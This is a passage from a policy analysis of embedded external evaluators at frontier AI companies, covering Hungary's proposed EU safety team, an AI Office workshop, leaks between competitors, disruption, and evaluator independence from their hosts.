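All these proposals leave the company free to ignore what the evaluators find. Hungary wants to go further, and in October it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, as Bede (2026) reports. The experts could take part in development and testing, assess the risks, and slow down or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous.

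Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels. He argued that voluntary promises by companies are not enough, and pointed to a recent essay in which Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent outside experts in development and testing. The essay gives the general idea some support, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to accepting EU officials who can halt its work.

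The minister's remarks, as Bede reports them, don't settle who would appoint the experts or pay them, and Bede records no response from other governments. The choice matters a great deal. If each company paid its own team, the experts would have the same conflict of interest as a hired evaluator. If the EU paid, the cost would be high by the AI Office's standards. Assume teams of six at ten providers, at €150,000 per person a year:

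10 × 6 × €150,000 = €9 million a year

That is almost as much as the AI Office's entire €9.08 million tender for technical help with AI safety. A levy on providers, collected and spent by the Commission, would avoid both problems but would need a legal basis.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies with the power to stop development would require lawmakers to amend the AI Act or pass a new one. The Act largely excludes research and development before release, and the Commission can demand employee-level access, but only for particular evaluations. EU officials also can't enter offices in California, though the EU could make admitting them a condition of selling models in Europe. For the companies, this would come close to the general licence that the Act avoids.

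### The AI Office's workshop in January 2027

On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to apply for an online workshop on embedded evaluations, to be held in January 2027. The workshop is a consultation and doesn't oblige any company to admit evaluators. The Office selects participants based on the proposals they submit, and will then send them a consolidated document for comment.

The questions in the European Commission's call cover many of the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic:

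- **Qualifications.** The Office asks what embedded evaluators need beyond its baseline criteria for external evaluators, and who could grade them. It also wants to know how to take confidential work into account, since an evaluator may be unable to show anyone its best reports.
- **Access.** Evaluators might get internal-only models, training data, logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. The Office asks how long access should last and how to settle disputes about widening the scope.
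- **Publication.** It asks on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether the report should indicate what is missing and how this affects the conclusions.

The Office particularly welcomes input from people who have conducted embedded evaluations or will do so soon. They know the practical problems best, but they also stand to benefit from more such work. The Office should therefore also hear from critics and from smaller providers, for whom hosting six evaluators permanently would be a real burden.

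The workshop seems unlikely for now to create a duty to host evaluators, though a provider might worry that it will do so indirectly, because the Act requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art" and the workshop is about the state of the art in embedded evaluation. The Act doesn't require external evaluators in every case, so the Office could hardly use it to demand embedded ones. The Office could more easily add embedded evaluation to a future version of the Code of Practice, which providers could decline to sign.

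### Leaks between competitors

An embedded evaluator sees more of a company's secrets than an ordinary tester does, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who has learned why one company's training method works may be able to help the other just by asking a well-chosen question, without stealing any files.

METR's rules set six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

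A cooling-off period between rivals is the most direct safeguard, but it takes up scarce people. Suppose evaluators spend a year at one company and must then wait six months before they enter another. To keep six at each of ten providers, the evaluation organisations would need:

60 × 18 / 12 = 90 people

Without the waiting period, they would need 60 evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum already believes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. But the other 30 could spend their six-month wait on public research or open models, so less of their work would be lost than it seems. Information about training methods also goes out of date quickly, so a short wait is more useful than it would be in a slower industry.

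### Disruption

Evaluators take up employees' time. If six evaluators each spend an hour a day questioning an employee, the company loses six working hours a day, less than one full-time job. This is trivial for a large developer, but the questions will often go to the same few engineers, perhaps in the busiest week of a training run.

OpenAI's approved list of employees limits this disruption, but it also lets the company decide whom evaluators hear from. It would be better to give evaluators open access to staff and protect a few key people with fixed hours for questions. An agreed procedure for disputes would also help. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, so it doesn't have to argue with the engineers.

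Embedded evaluation need not delay a release, because most of the work takes place during development. It could save time if evaluators who already know the systems need less preparation for the final tests. Hungary's proposal, however, would give the team the power to stop training, which could cause the delay that developers fear.

### Evaluators who depend on their hosts

Evaluators who work in a company's office for months tend to become friends with its staff, and they may start to share the company's view of what is normal. Gyges argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

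The last point is the most important, because it undermines Amodei's comparison with banks. A bank supervisor works for a public authority, and the bank can't remove them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants as another model for embedded evaluation. Those inspectors also work for a regulator.

Bak-Coleman is more concerned with the evaluators' ties to each other and to the industry. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. Agreement between METR and Transluce at OpenAI would therefore be somewhat weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected evaluators, though the tie isn't evidence of bias.

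So far, the evaluators have been willing to criticise the companies they evaluate. METR questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own warning threshold, and Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI's terms while its pilot was under way. But it is still early, and evaluators grow more dependent on the companies over time. Transluce hopes to expand its programme and needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, so a harsh report could put its plans at risk.

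Rotation can reduce the personal side of this problem. If an organisation replaces two of its six evaluators every four months, each stays for a year and four always know the company's systems. A cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job at the host company would also help. The company could still end the arrangement, so the Forum wants protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. A contract could also require the company to give the AI Office its reasons for ending access early.

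### Choices that access alone does not reveal

Martino Lena agrees that access is necessary but doubts that it is enough, because additional experts still judge a model by the developer's standards. METR's review of Anthropic partly illustrates this, since METR could judge whether the July models had crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written.

Some choices also concern the whole company. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release and committed to embedded evaluators a few days later. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that the public has to rely on that good faith.

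Martino Lena may underestimate what an evaluator inside the company can learn. Someone who reads the internal discussion of a threshold can see which stricter versions the company rejected and why. But the evaluator has to know there was a choice to ask about, and be allowed to publish the answer. Embedded evaluators could also use the list of such judgments that she wants in the next version of the Code to guide their interviews, and then report which decisions the company explained and which it refused to discuss.
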